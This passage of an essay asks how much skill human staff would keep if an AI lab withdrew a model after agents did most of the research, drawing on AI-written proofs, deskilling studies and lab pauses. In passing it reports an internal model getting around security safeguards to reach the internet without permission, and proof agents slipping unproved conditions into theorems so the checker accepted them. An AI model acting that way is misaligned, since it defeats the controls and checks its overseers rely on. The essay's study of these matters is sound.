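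The people in charge can't have read much of the proof. At 300 lines an hour, one person working full-time would need more than twenty years to get through its 13 million lines. On the night the last step was finished, someone on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now proved, and an agent answered with a list of the checks still to come. The team recompiled the proof outside the platform the next morning, built it as a single project the day after, and ran two independent checking programs. At least one human reviewer did follow part of the argument closely enough to point out which of Mazur's methods the agents had used.

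The published record consists of 60,474 files, almost all of them machine-written. Anthropic removed the agents' notes before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the files have no comments. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. Moving the record to a newer version of Lean meant changing 26 percent of the main proof files, and 19 percent needed individual repairs. Claude made these criticisms after the team asked it to assess the proof about two weeks after the run. Claude also chose most of the excerpts in Anthropic's published timeline, and Anthropic has not independently checked the mathematics in them.

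### Proving it again with most of the record missing

Anthropic's November run came close to testing what would happen if the record were lost. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents proved the theorem again without internet access, Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas from the August proof, which contained 29,511 theorems. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

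So Anthropic could have lost nearly all of the 13 million lines with little harm. The 59 milestones were probably the most valuable thing the agents received, because they showed how to divide the problem, and they would fit on a few pages.

However, the agents were running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and a rollback would leave a laboratory with an older model. The August model was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, and its agents had failed until they had the Prove2Me platform. A team that went back to that model would need the platform again, so the rollback would bring back into use some human know-how that the newer model had made unnecessary.

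The engineers also learned from setting up the second run. When the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart. The engineers therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine and gave all of them a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. This taught them something useful about managing agents, but no number theory. The team could not have proved the theorem by hand in anything like 11 days, before or after August.

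### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces that make up all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians worked for decades to prove that the list of these pieces is complete, and their proof is roughly 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that wrote the whole proof in Lean in 24 days.

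People were much more involved in this project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them credited with mathematical work. The fullest account of what these people decided is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. They began on 1 October with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the first agents started claiming tasks the next day.

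Staff soon found that agents sometimes added an unproved condition to a theorem and then used it in the proof. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid for a weaker theorem. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such conditions. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one intermediate goal, so the staff divided the remaining problems into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

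The original papers also contained mistakes. Axiom's staff and agents had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems with them. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important tool in the classification. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always gives another member of the family, and the agents found a case where it does not. The theorem is still true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, so the project needed a different proof. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The key idea for the new proof came from a theory Solomon had put forward in 1976, and the agents proved a new theorem to complete the proof. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof that did not need the new theorem.

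In this project, people learned most where the agents got stuck. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, by contrast, agents found that a statement was false, corrected it and finished that branch of the proof in less than three hours, without needing to tell anyone. If better agents get stuck less often, the people in charge will have fewer chances to learn what the work involves.

If Axiom lost all 43.1 million lines, its staff would still know the overall plan, the fault in Walter's argument and two ways around it, which could make a second attempt a good deal easier. But they would need agents to write the code again, and they would have to find many of the sources again, because the plan they first gave the agents drew on 139 papers and books and the finished project lists 715. They might also want to consult Lyons and Solomon again. That was possible in 2026, but a team working a generation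 later might have only their papers.

### An algorithm that people simplified

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. If each link in a network has a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Their algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for one like it for decades.

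In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes a paper's three authors as saying that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three verified, simplified and clarified the ideas. The record they left is an ordinary research paper, written for people.

Khanna, Putterman and Song could probably reconstruct the algorithm if every copy of the paper disappeared. To simplify an argument, a mathematician has to find out which parts of it are necessary, and Polanyi thought a pupil could not avoid this kind of effort. Axiom's mathematicians must have made a similar effort to find their shorter route. It is much less certain that Khanna, Putterman and Song could find the next such algorithm without the model, since they had not found this one.

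*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the spanning-tree team gained more from the model's work than the Fermat team gained from a far larger proof. Bessis also describes the opposite case, in which he understood a result but left almost no record of it for anyone else. He calls it his best theorem, but he never wrote out the proof and mentioned the result only in a remark at the bottom of his last conference slide.

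People can only start simplifying a result once the agents have produced it, and the work takes time. In an accelerated run, the agents might produce several more results before staff have finished studying the first.

### How AI companies divide the work

AI research is mostly experiments and software, with no equivalent of Lean to confirm that the result is right. Agents have built substantial software with little human help. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. At 300 lines an hour, one person could read all of it in about eight weeks, so in this case someone could still learn afterwards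 what the agents had done.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23 percent. The rate varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

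These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show what share of all research the agents did. The figure for monitoring still matters for tacit knowledge, because engineers learn to recognize a bad loss curve by watching runs. If agents take over most of the monitoring, newcomers may never learn this, even if people still make all the larger decisions.

Google DeepMind said in October that AI was writing most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, though Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over its daily management in August, said in an interview the next month that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor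 in recent gains.

A person can steer a change without learning much about it. Peng steered the agents by telling them to finish Mazur's theorem, but he left all the mathematics to them. The 88 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of changes a person helped to write, and it is weak evidence of how many a person could write again. Even so, someone at Google DeepMind had been involved in nearly nine changes out of ten. If either company had withdrawn its newest model in late 2026, its staff would probably have been better off than the Fermat team would have been without agents.

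### Forty improvements: a hypothetical example

Suppose that in an accelerated run, agents test thousands of ideas for training models with less computing and keep 40 of them. Together the 40 make training 3.26 times as efficient, so a model of the same quality needs 31 percent as much computing. The laboratory then withdraws the model and seals the records, leaving the staff with only what they remember. These numbers are invented.

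Improvements of this kind multiply. If each of the 40 makes training 3 percent more efficient, the total is 1.03⁴⁰, or 3.26. A logarithmic scale turns the multiplication into addition, so that equal improvements count equally:

share kept = log(gain from remembered improvements) / log(3.26)

The gains may also be unequal. If five of the improvements give 20 percent each and the other 35 give about 0.8 percent each, the total is again 3.26, but how much of it the staff keep now depends on which improvements they remember.

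| What the staff remember | Efficiency compared with before the run | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 40 equal improvements | 1.34 times | 25% |
| Ten small improvements, in the unequal case | 1.08 times | 7% |
| All 35 small improvements | 1.31 times | 23% |
| The five large improvements | 2.49 times | 77% |

Someone who remembers five improvements can therefore retain more than three times as much as someone who remembers 35. A laboratory would learn little about how much its staff had retained by counting the improvements they could list.

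If the staff remember ten of the 40 improvements at random, they keep a quarter of the gain on average, whether the gains are equal or unequal. The result varies more when the gains are unequal, with about a 22 percent chance that the ten include none of the large improvements. The spread of gains matters so much because people are much more likely to remember the large ones. Managers would discuss a change that cut the computing bill by a sixth, but an improvement of 0.8 percent might be hard to tell from the ordinary variation between experiments, and few people would have a reason to read about it.

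The example assumes that each improvement works independently. But a large improvement might depend on several small ones that nobody remembers. For example, a faster training method might be stable only with a particular setting. The five improvements would then be worth less than 77 percent until someone found the missing setting.

A proof is also a poor analogy for training models here. Mathematicians who remembered 77 percent of the steps in a proof would still have no proof, but engineers with 77 percent of the gain would train models two and a half times as efficiently as before.

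### Remembering an idea and carrying it out

The example has so far assumed that the staff can use every improvement they remember. But they may know only that a certain way of mixing the data worked, much as British veterans of Los Alamos knew what a component should be like but not always how to make it. Suppose the staff remember all five large improvements but can carry out only two alone. Training would then be 1.44 times as efficient as before the run, and they would keep 31 percent of the gain.

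An older model may be able to carry out the other three. If it can, the staff are back to 77 percent without remembering anything more. The November proof worked in a similar way, with people supplying a page or two of milestones and the agents doing the rest. Anyone assessing a rollback therefore has to consider the ideas that staff remember together with the ability of the surviving agents, because with weak agents the staff may be stuck at 31 percent however good their memories are.

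The agents would probably have a harder job than the ones that proved Fermat's theorem again, because no program could confirm each step as they went.

### What never reached a human

The agents in the example rejected thousands of ideas, and the staff may never have heard of most of them. With the records sealed, the older agents would have to test many of the same bad ideas again, even if the staff remembered all 40 good ones.

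The agents in the Fermat run produced about six billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 150 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic published a passage from the ninth day in which an agent worked out a neat way to prove a lemma by counting the zeros of a function, then gave it up because the proof needed a result the project did not yet have. There may be many similar passages that no person has seen.

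Some of what the agents knew was about their own earlier work. On the tenth day, one agent took a little over two hours to finish a step that another had estimated would take weeks. It wrote in an update that this was mainly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise". If the laboratory had withdrawn the model that evening and kept every file, its staff would have had the earlier proof and the unfinished step, but without that update they would have had no particular reason to connect the two.

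## Experiments on watching and delegating: what people can do afterwards

During an accelerated run, staff would spend much of their time watching agents work or approving the results. The controlled experiments on watching and delegating involve much simpler skills, from throwing darts to writing short programs, and last two hours at most. But they measure what people can do afterwards separately from what people think they can do.

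### Watching a skill twenty times

*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people. Participants typically watched a short video of someone performing a skill well, either once or 20 times in a row, without practising it. In the first experiment, 1,003 people judged whether they could pull a tablecloth off a table without upsetting the dishes. On a scale of 1 to 7, those who had watched the trick 20 times rated their chances at 3.91 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who had watched it once. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds did not significantly change people's confidence.

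The next three experiments compared people's expectations with their performance.

| Skill | Predicted, seen once | Predicted, seen 20 times | Actual, seen once | Actual, seen 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rated from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (percent) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

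In each experiment, the extra viewings raised expectations but made no significant difference to performance. Kardas and O'Brien think viewers learn what the steps are but not what it feels like to take them. In the last experiment, people who had watched someone juggle became less sure of their progress once they held the pins themselves.

These results are weaker evidence against watching than they may seem. Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments show only that 19 more viewings of the same few seconds did not help. Participants also had only one attempt, right after watching. Those who had watched more might have learned faster if they had then practised, as the British laser builders did after their visits.

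The overconfidence could still cause trouble after a rollback, when managers ask staff which of the agents' methods they could repeat. It may also lead people to judge each other too harshly. In follow-up experiments, Wald (2020) found that people who had watched a success 20 times judged someone else's failed attempt more harshly, and that trying the skill themselves made them less harsh. A manager who had spent six months watching agents train models might be too quick to blame researchers who struggled to do it without the agents.

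### Programmers who let AI write the code

Delegating differs from watching because the person still sets the task and is responsible for the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), both working at Anthropic, tested what programmers learn when they delegate to AI. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use a GPT-4o assistant that would write complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

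The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users did not finish significantly faster. They scored lower at every level of experience, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

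Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
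| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI, so using AI did not in itself prevent learning. The two people with the highest scores had let the AI write their code, like the first group, but then questioned it until they understood. This is encouraging for staff who watch agents, but it comes from only two people, and everyone chose their own method. Those who asked more questions may have been more curious, and might have learned more with any method.

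Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less with agents, which require fewer questions than a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

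The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent users did worse. A laboratory that kept its agents' code after a rollback might therefore not notice at first how little its staff understood. If it withdrew the code too, the staff would lose that advantage and would still understand less.

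Reviewing seemed to teach the students something. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for the six who let changes through automatically. But those seven had also known more to begin with, and even they scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

Losing the AI can also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 for the first 12, then lost it without warning. On the last three, they did worse and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. Twelve problems are too few to make someone forget fractions, so they had probably lost motivation or missed the chance to warm up. Poor work in the first week after AI is withdrawn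 would therefore be weak evidence that staff had lost a skill.

Not every study has found harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites one in which a code generator did not damage the learning of 69 people aged 10 to 17.

A laboratory that wanted to test its own staff without AI would have to supervise them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent of another group still did.

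### Doctors working without AI again

These experiments mostly concern people learning something new. A better-known study, of Polish endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera), is used as evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have. Late in 2021, four centres began using AI that marks possible growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of those they examined without it afterwards.

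In the second period, the doctors alternated between working with and without AI, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused when it was off. That would be a change in attention, which might pass if the AI were removed permanently.

The doctors may not have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not rule out other differences between patients, and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

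One result in the study also points to another cause. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. This difference was not significant after adjustment, but AI usually raises the detection rate. Something about the patients or the workload may have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI.

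A later trial in Norway was better designed to test for a lasting loss, because the doctors used AI for a time and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

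| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep some of that improvement. But after adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors did no better once the AI was removed than before they had used it. Seeing a computer mark polyps during about 90 examinations each had apparently not taught them to find more on their own. The result is tentative because three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

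*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a longer period, at one centre in Japan that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving in those rooms, while weaker ones showed no significant change.

These studies give little reason to think that a few months of AI assistance destroys an expert's skill. But the endoscopists still steered the camera and watched the screen in every examination, with or without AI, and staff in an accelerated run might not do the equivalent. The results are therefore reassuring about people who keep doing the work with AI's help, but they don't show whether people who hand it over keep their skill.

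### What staff say about their own skills

None of these experiments tested people who train frontier models. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The study relied on self-reports and did not measure skills. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

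Some thought their skills were fading. One said that an engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and so learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer learns less. Another was "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but thought the skills could come back if needed. Research on relearning partly supports this, at least for skills the person once had. Others didn't think they were losing anything important, and one said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. A few did some tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

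Staff also took most of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. The laboratory may lose some transactional knowledge even if the juniors lost nothing as individuals.

The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Employees of a company that sells AI might also exaggerate its benefits. But Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own understanding partly matched their test results, and that agent users knew they understood less. People may judge a skill more accurately when they have just tried to use it than when they have only watched it.

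Developers elsewhere have similar worries. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey in which 64 percent named skill degradation as a challenge, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often and had less control over the code's design. But they reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems on their own about as often as before. If they are right, they still practise some of the most important skills but do less of the background reading that the Anthropic engineer valued.

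### Whether experts learn more from watching

A laboratory could reply that its staff are not students. An experienced engineer who watches an agent change a training program can tell routine changes from surprising ones, and may need to see a new trick only once. The physicists who learned to build the TEA laser from a visit were already laser specialists, and someone who knew nothing about lasers would hardly have noticed the metal frame that kept the wire short.

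There is some evidence for this. In Balepur's experiment, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood the agent's code better. In Japan, only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved in the rooms without AI. But they may have improved for other reasons, since the centre had no group of doctors who never used AI for comparison.

Other results count against it. The experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing measurable from the AI. Among the students in Balepur's study who used the agent, those with more knowledge understood its code better but were no better at extending it. In the chatbot group, more knowledgeable students were better at extending the code. More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had at least seven years' experience, and those who used AI still learned less than equally experienced programmers who did not.

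These programmers were experts in Python but beginners in Trio. Staff in an accelerated run would probably be in the same position. If an agent found a better setting for a familiar method, they could learn it quickly because only the setting would be new. If the agent invented a method unlike any they had used, their experience would help them follow the explanation, but they would have no more practice with the method than anyone else.

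### Four jobs in an accelerated run

How much the staff retained would also depend on what they did during the run. The table gives a rough guess for four competent engineers, each doing one job for six months while agents do the rest.

| Job | Would probably keep | Would probably lack | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading summaries | Which ideas worked and roughly how much they helped | The ability to carry them out | Extrapolated from experiments on physical skills |
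| Reviewing code | An understanding of the parts she read closely | Practice in writing and fixing such code | Experiments on small programs |
| Choosing experiments | A sense of what is worth trying | Practice in running the experiments | Almost entirely extrapolation |
| Repairing failures | Skill in finding faults | Knowledge of the parts that never failed | Experiments on small programs, extrapolated to large runs |

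All four would also lose some of their earlier skill at whatever they had stopped doing.

The engineer who reads summaries would be like the people who watched the tablecloth trick, except that she has not even seen the work done. She may be less overconfident than they were, since extra reading did not raise people's confidence as extra watching did. What she remembers could still be valuable, especially if it includes the few largest improvements.

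The evidence is most direct for the code reviewer. She would learn more by asking why the agent wrote each file the way it did than by checking that the tests pass. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14. Those who read code carefully accepted fewer bugs, but developers sometimes accepted code they could not explain. Assuming that she could keep up careful reading for six months is an extrapolation, since Balepur's students reviewed a single small game, not the output of dozens of agents.

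The engineer who chooses experiments would keep practising her judgement, as long as she learned how each experiment turned out. Like the older weapons designers, she could predict each result beforehand. If she only approved the agents' proposals, she would be closer to a reviewer. In 2025 Anthropic's staff mostly kept design decisions and questions of taste, but they expected to hand over more as models improved. After a rollback to an older model, her judgement might also not fit the new conditions. She would be used to agents that could try a hundred ideas overnight, and would have to become more selective with a model that could try only ten.

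The engineer who repairs failures would probably keep the most useful skills, because fixing errors seems to be how Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned to debug. But she would have to find the faults herself. The people who kept asking the AI to find or check errors scored lowest on the quiz, and more of Anthropic's staff used Claude daily for debugging than for any other task. As agents improve, only the hardest failures would reach her. By the end of the run she might have repaired just a few of these, and be out of practice with the ordinary faults that an older model would leave for her to fix.

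## Pauses and research bans: whether a laboratory can unlearn on purpose

Staff in an accelerated run would lose practice unintentionally, but a laboratory can also stop some of its work deliberately. In late 2026, two leading companies delayed training new models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Both companies acted out of concern for safety, not to make their staff forget anything, but their pauses give some idea of how much practice stops when a company slows down.

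### What Anthropic stopped doing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes the delay as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

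During the delay, nobody at Anthropic can practise watching or repairing a full-scale run of the next model, which engineers seldom get to do anyway. They would lose about a third of their experience in a complete stop of six weeks, even at the fastest rate of forgetting that economists have estimated for shipyards. But Anthropic's researchers are still doing smaller-scale work, which Amodei expects to make up some of the delay, "but far from all".

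Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This only postpones learning how to work with the new model, since people have not used it yet and so have nothing to forget. Meanwhile they keep working with its predecessor, which gives them a little practice for a rollback.

A change in staffing could have a more lasting effect. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. If these employees stay away for years, they may lose their feel for very large training runs, although many will presumably keep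 training smaller models to test safety methods.

### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues during the delay and the delay happens only once. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

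A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. The table gives Lifland's estimates for two milestones. It also gives an estimate for superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model.

| Wait after training each model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
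|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Amodei wants legislation to require the longer wait. For that case, Lifland assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. The figures are medians of wide ranges.

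They also depend on how far a laboratory can get with its older models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the critic Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found. Gould and Bostock attribute the shorter delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If they are right, rolling back by one generation would usually slow a laboratory only a little, unless the withdrawn model was far better than its predecessor.

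### Discarding a practice and forgetting it

Organisation theorists use the word "unlearning" in a sense that does not fit these pauses. In 1981 Bo Hedberg used it for the process by which learners discard knowledge, often because it no longer fits their circumstances. Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, who studied hotels in Cuba with foreign partners, later classified organisational forgetting by whether it was intentional and whether the knowledge was new or well established. A hotel might lose a new idea because nobody made it part of the routine, or an old skill because nobody kept it up. Managers might also deliberately stop a new practice from becoming routine, or get rid of an old one.

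Methods that agents invented in the few months before a rollback would still be new, so a laboratory could stop using them before its teams came to depend on them. The general skill of training models is much better established, and most of the staff's daily work would maintain it.

In either case, discarding a practice is different from forgetting it. A laboratory that stops using a data-mixing method its agents invented has discarded it that day, but an engineer who knows the method could start using it again the next morning. Unlearning in Hedberg's sense can therefore be complete while everyone still remembers the old practice.

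The American government stopped testing nuclear weapons but tried hard to preserve the knowledge of how to do it. A presidential directive of 1993 required the weapons laboratories to be able to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months. Ritchie describes how they assigned staff to the task, ran exercises and kept a list of experienced retirees. Yet John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". A Johns Hopkins report later concluded, in 2021, that the country would struggle to meet the deadline because the test teams had long since dispersed and first-hand knowledge had faded.

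Nobody has tried to hold a test, so this is still a prediction. The Department of Energy was more optimistic in 2017, when it planned for a simple test within 6 to 10 months if officials waived some of the usual requirements. But a fully instrumented test would require people from about 15 specialities to work together, and exercises give them only partial practice. The forgetting took decades and happened despite the government's orders, although the government could end testing itself with a single decision.

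### Why a lost skill can come back

Ritchie treats losing skill as only one part of unmaking a weapons complex, which also depends on shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. He borrows a distinction from Zahar Koretsky, who studies how technologies decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but everything needed to start again remains. In strong decline, the links between those elements are so badly broken that nobody can easily restore them, perhaps because the equipment is gone and the people who understood it have died.

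Some of this began in the United States in the 1990s without anyone planning it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the nuclear arsenal lost much of its purpose. Senior officials paid it less attention, and officers saw fewer reasons to make a career in nuclear work. Closing the Rocky Flats plant ended production of a submarine warhead, and officials thought moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Only a large and expensive effort stopped further decline.

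The United States tried to manage the decline in the former Soviet Union. It helped Russia secure or dismantle weapons and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly through science centres in Moscow and Kyiv. A 1998 agreement was meant to bring commercial businesses to Russia's closed nuclear cities. These programmes gave people other ways to use their skills, and so less reason to sell them to another country's weapons programme.

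Ritchie thinks no process can guarantee that disarmament is irreversible, because a determined enough state could probably rebuild its weapons. Changing what people want may therefore matter as much as reducing what they can do. A laboratory that had just rolled back a model would be at the weak end of his scale, because it would still have its chips, money and commercial rivals, and its staff would still think their job was to train better models.

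### What a long research ban would stop

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a plan for a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China that could last for decades.

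Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Meta's OPT-175B run would have taken about 3 × 10²³. Engineers could still do a run of that size with permission, and they would still have to deal with broken machines and unstable loss curves, so much of the craft would survive even a very long ban.

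Other parts of this knowledge would get less practice. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many places to escape monitoring. A new international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could keep using approved methods, but they would have far fewer chances to choose between promising new ones and find out whether they had been right.

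The draft also bans funding, publishing, supervising and teaching forbidden research. That would make it hard to pass on skills by working side by side, which the laser builders and weapons designers relied on. But the draft allows and encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. That work would give researchers other jobs, as the American programmes did for Soviet scientists, and would also keep many related skills in use.

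Scher and colleagues think enforcing the ban is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Interviews might reveal what someone is working on, but they would be a poor test of what that person could still do, since people know more than they can say. Finding an unlisted method in an approved training run would give inspectors a better clue. Their task would be to stop people from using their knowledge, whether or not some of it had been forgotten.

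The draft agreement is weaker on know-how held in AI models. It lets people keep running existing models, which Scher and colleagues did not think were obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much when they wrote it. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing many research tasks without help. An agreement that let such agents do research would preserve much of the skill, however much the staff forgot. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

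### Sealing records and moving people

A single laboratory could try some of the same measures after a rollback. The quickest would be to lock away the logs, code and checkpoints from the accelerated run. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut the British off from Los Alamos. Under the act, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless a government commission decided otherwise.

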